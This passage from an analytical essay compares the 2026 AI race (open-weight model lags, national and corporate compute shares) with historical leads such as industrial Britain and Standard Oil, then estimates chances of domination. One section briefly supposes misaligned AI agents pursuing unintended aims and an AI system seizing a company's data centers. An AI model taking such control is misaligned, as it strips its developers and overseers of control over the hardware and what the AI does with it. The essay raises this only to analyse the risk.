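The gap in other skills could be larger, because public scores cover only the models that companies choose to release. Suppose company A releases a model it finished 120 days ago, and eight days later company B releases an equally good one that it finished 30 days before. A finished its model 98 days before B did. If the two delays were swapped, B would have been 82 days ahead. An eight-day gap between releases could therefore hide a lead of about three months for either company.

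### How far behind are the followers?

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its weights, so anyone with enough chips can run it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures a model's lag as the number of days since a public closed model first reached the same score. The best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

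Other measures give longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about four months, partly from the length of tasks models can complete. Mantell and Stewart report a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors.

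These AI lags are all far shorter than Britain's lead of several decades over Germany. But Britain's lead measured how widely it used modern industry, which followers could match only by building mines, railways and factories, while an AI lag measures the quality of the best model. A country could have an excellent model and still be many years behind in using it.

Raschka's lag also doesn't predict how long open-weight developers will need to catch up. Closed models took about ten weeks to get from Kimi's score of 337 to Fable 5.2's 368. An open-weight developer might take longer if it has fewer chips, or less time if it can copy what the leader did.

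### America's share of AI compute

The newest national figures come from Epoch AI, which uses customs records to trace where AI chips end up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, the Taipei journalist 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is about 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are less powerful.

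Epoch AI's better-known estimate for May 2025 gave the United States about 75% and China 15%. It came from a different source, a list of large computing clusters, so the drop from 15% to 10% doesn't show that China's share fell. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers had brought China the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) by the end of 2025, when the world had the equivalent of about 20 million. If the customs figures missed every smuggled chip, China's share would be about three percentage points higher on the central estimate and eight on the highest. Chinese companies can also legally rent many chips in other countries.

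These corrections leave the United States with well over half of AI compute. Its share is also almost three times its share of world output at market exchange rates. Britain was in a similar position in coal and iron, with a modest share of the world economy but a very large share of the newest industry.

Britain mined its own coal, and American factories made the manufactured goods in the 1953 figure. By contrast, the United States designs most AI chips but depends on the Taiwanese company TSMC to make them. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that TSMC makes 90% of the most advanced logic chips, using machines that only ASML sells. America's 78% is therefore the share of new chips that go to America, which makes a much smaller share itself.

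The American share also depends on how fast companies can build data centers. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) modeled the returns from the same data center in ten countries, not including China. The United States ranked second, after the United Arab Emirates, but a one-year delay would drop it to fifth. Britain's coal advantage was harder to lose because it came from natural deposits.

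China would have trouble closing the gap by itself. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. A large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Does the compute lead matter more than the model lead?

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is a nine-to-one lead in compute rather than a few months' lead in research. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments, and put more AI workers into the economy or, if necessary, the military. If Parrack is right, industrial Britain and the postwar United States are better comparisons for the American lead than the nuclear monopoly.

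So far the compute lead has produced only a small lead in models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a lower ratio of five to one and still expects China to be three to six months behind. It attributes this to both countries dividing their chips among many companies and among uses other than AI development.

Parrack considers what would happen if China pooled its compute and the United States couldn't. By Epoch AI's figures, China has about 10% of the world's AI compute, while OpenAI used 10 to 15% at the end of 2025. A single project with all of China's chips would therefore have been roughly as large as OpenAI, even though the United States as a whole had about seven times as much compute as China. A country's share of compute is a poor guide to the size of its largest project, just as America's share of world output after 1945 was a poor guide to how much Congress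 would let the president spend.

### Google, Nvidia and Standard Oil

Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than any other company, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025. No single company has a share close to Standard Oil's 90% of refining.

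The companies with the best models own very little of this hardware. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. This arrangement resembles the oil business of the 1870s, with cloud companies in the place of the railroads. Google rents chips to Anthropic and also develops competing models, like a railroad that also runs a refinery.

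Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much compute each leading developer used in December 2025:

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
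| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI had only about 10% more compute than Google DeepMind, and the ranges overlap so much that Google DeepMind could have had more. Anthropic used about two-thirds as much as OpenAI and had the top-scoring model eleven months later, so the most compute doesn't guarantee the best model.

The market could still become much more concentrated. Epoch AI considers what would happen if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled. Their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that they couldn't grow faster than the whole industry for long, and Epoch AI doubts that the industry could quadruple its compute every year unless AI greatly sped up the economy.

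Nvidia is closer to Standard Oil, but how close depends on what counts as its market. Its chips provide over 60% of the world's AI compute, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), while IAPS puts its share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95%. The figures differ partly because Google has kept most of its chips for its own data centers, so a count of chips on the market excludes them. The judges in the Alcoa case similarly had to decide whether to count aluminum that the company used itself. Under Judge Hand's rule of thumb, Nvidia would be a doubtful case at the lower figure and a monopoly at 95%.

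### Hanson's factors

In "Friendliness Factors", a post from the 2008 debate, Hanson listed more than a dozen factors that affect how unequal a competition's results will be. Four of them separate the precedents most clearly. Leaks and dependence on other firms' inputs make results more equal, while cumulative advantage (winning once makes it easier to win again) makes them less equal. Law can have either effect.

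| | Atomic bomb | America after 1945 | Industrial Britain | Standard Oil | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | Some, through spies | Many, through trade and aid | Many, despite bans | Many, since refining was easy to learn | Many, within months |
| Dependence on others' inputs | Low, except for uranium | Low | High for cotton | High for railroads | Very high for chips and data centers |
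| Cumulative advantage | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Legal limits on the leader | Few | Few | Few | Strong | Strong for companies, weak for countries |

**Leaks.** AI most resembles industrial Britain in how its technology leaks, but it spreads faster. Developers can learn from published weights, and also from closed models by training on their output, a method called distillation. Anthropic has urged the American government to disrupt Chinese efforts to distill American models. Britain's laws against recruiting its workers for work abroad had a similar aim. Distillers are probably at least as hard to tell from ordinary customers as emigrating mechanics were from ordinary passengers.

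**Dependence on others' inputs.** AI developers rely on outsiders, and sometimes on competitors, more than any of the four historical leaders did. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its rival xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Hanson argued that suppliers share in the winner's gains. They can also refuse to sell, as the railroads could have refused Standard Oil. An AI developer that wanted to dominate everyone would have to keep its suppliers' cooperation or do without them.

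**Cumulative advantage.** A better model brings in customers, whose money pays for more compute, which helps build the next model. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. Standard Oil had a similar cycle, in which large shipments won it lower freight rates and lower rates helped it buy more refineries. The atomic bomb had no such cycle, since owning one didn't help the United States pay for the next. AI might have a stronger cycle than Standard Oil did because the product can also do some of the research.

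**Legal limits.** The American government could break up or take over an American AI company, as it broke up Standard Oil, but no court can order the United States to give up its share of compute. Laws can also protect a leader. Hanson listed legal barriers that stop competitors from sharing information or inputs as a separate source of inequality, and export controls on chips are one such barrier. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes American policy as undecided between enforcing these controls strictly and bargaining over them with China, so this source of inequality could grow or shrink.

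### Stolen copies and disobedient agents

Hanson's list does not include theft that transfers a finished capability at once. Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the bomb, but Soviet engineers still had to produce the plutonium. A spy who stole a model's weights would have the working product and could run it as soon as chips were available.

Theft would not remove a lead in compute, though. If China stole the best American model and each country ran it on all of its chips, the United States could still run about seven copies for every one China ran. The lead would then look less like the nuclear monopoly and more like America's economic lead after 1945, when other countries knew how to make most of the same goods but couldn't make as many.

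The list also assumes that whoever wins the competition controls the winning product. But an AI system, unlike a bomb or a refinery, might act on goals of its own. Parrack's discussion of slowing AI development starts from a series of incidents in which misaligned AI agents pursued aims their developers did not intend. If a system like that took control of an American company's data centers, the chips would still appear as American in the statistics, but the United States would no longer have the power they provided.

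There are historical parallels in human agents who acted without approval from their superiors. Cortés sailed to Mexico against the orders of the governor of Cuba, who had put him in charge of the expedition. The East India Company fought wars that its directors in London had not planned. In both cases the home government eventually established its authority, because the agents needed its ships, recruits or legal recognition. An AI system that could maintain its own hardware would need less support from its owner.

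### What can four cases tell us?

None of the four precedents ended in world domination, so the simplest base rate is 0%. But four cases are too few to rule domination out. If each leader had a 30% chance of dominating the world, all four would still fail 24% of the time.

A common correction is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success after $s$ successes in $n$ cases as

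$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

For zero out of four this gives one in six, or about 17%. That may look like a reasonable forecast for an AI leader, but the result changes a great deal with the choice of cases:

| Cases | Successes | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The four precedents | 0 of 4 | 17% |
| Counting the United States once | 0 of 3 | 20% |
| Also leaving out Standard Oil | 0 of 2 | 25% |
| 100 leading countries and companies, none of which ruled the world | 0 of 100 | 1% |
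| The four precedents plus the conquests of Mexico, Peru and India | 3 of 7 | 44% |
| Also adding the failed expeditions to Florida | 3 of 9 | 36% |

There are good reasons for each of these changes. The nuclear monopoly and the economic lead belonged to the same country in the same years, and each affected what the other could achieve, so they are hardly independent tests. Standard Oil is a poor test of domination because it never tried to rule anything. But the changes raise the estimate from 17% to 25% without any new evidence that domination is possible. The rule starts from 50% when there are no cases, so a smaller sample leaves the estimate closer to 50%.

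Writers also picked these precedents because they are famous. Most technological leads are small and forgotten, and including them would push the estimate toward zero. But counting only world domination leaves out leaders who gained complete control of a smaller area. The last two rows count a success if the attackers took control of the territory they invaded. That sample is biased toward success, because people remember Cortés and Pizarro for winning.

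None of the four leaders had a technology that could improve itself, and a longer, fairer list would still have this gap. Better steam engines helped people make better machines, but people did the inventing. AI already does some AI research. Bogaart and colleagues note that Fable 5.2 scored above the recent trend and that AI's contributions to research could speed up progress, but they treat the score as a single data point.

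Some arithmetic shows how much this gap matters. Let $w$ be the chance that AI behaves like past technologies, $r$ the chance of domination if it does, and $u$ the chance of domination if it doesn't. The overall chance is

$$wr + (1-w)u$$

Suppose $w$ is 60%, $r$ is 5% and $u$ is 40%. The overall chance is then 19%. Raising $r$ to the 17% from Laplace's rule brings it to 26%, while raising $u$ to 80% instead brings it to 35%. All of these inputs are invented. The historical cases can help estimate only $r$, so an estimate of $u$ has to come from evidence about AI itself, such as how much AI research speeds up as AI does more of it.
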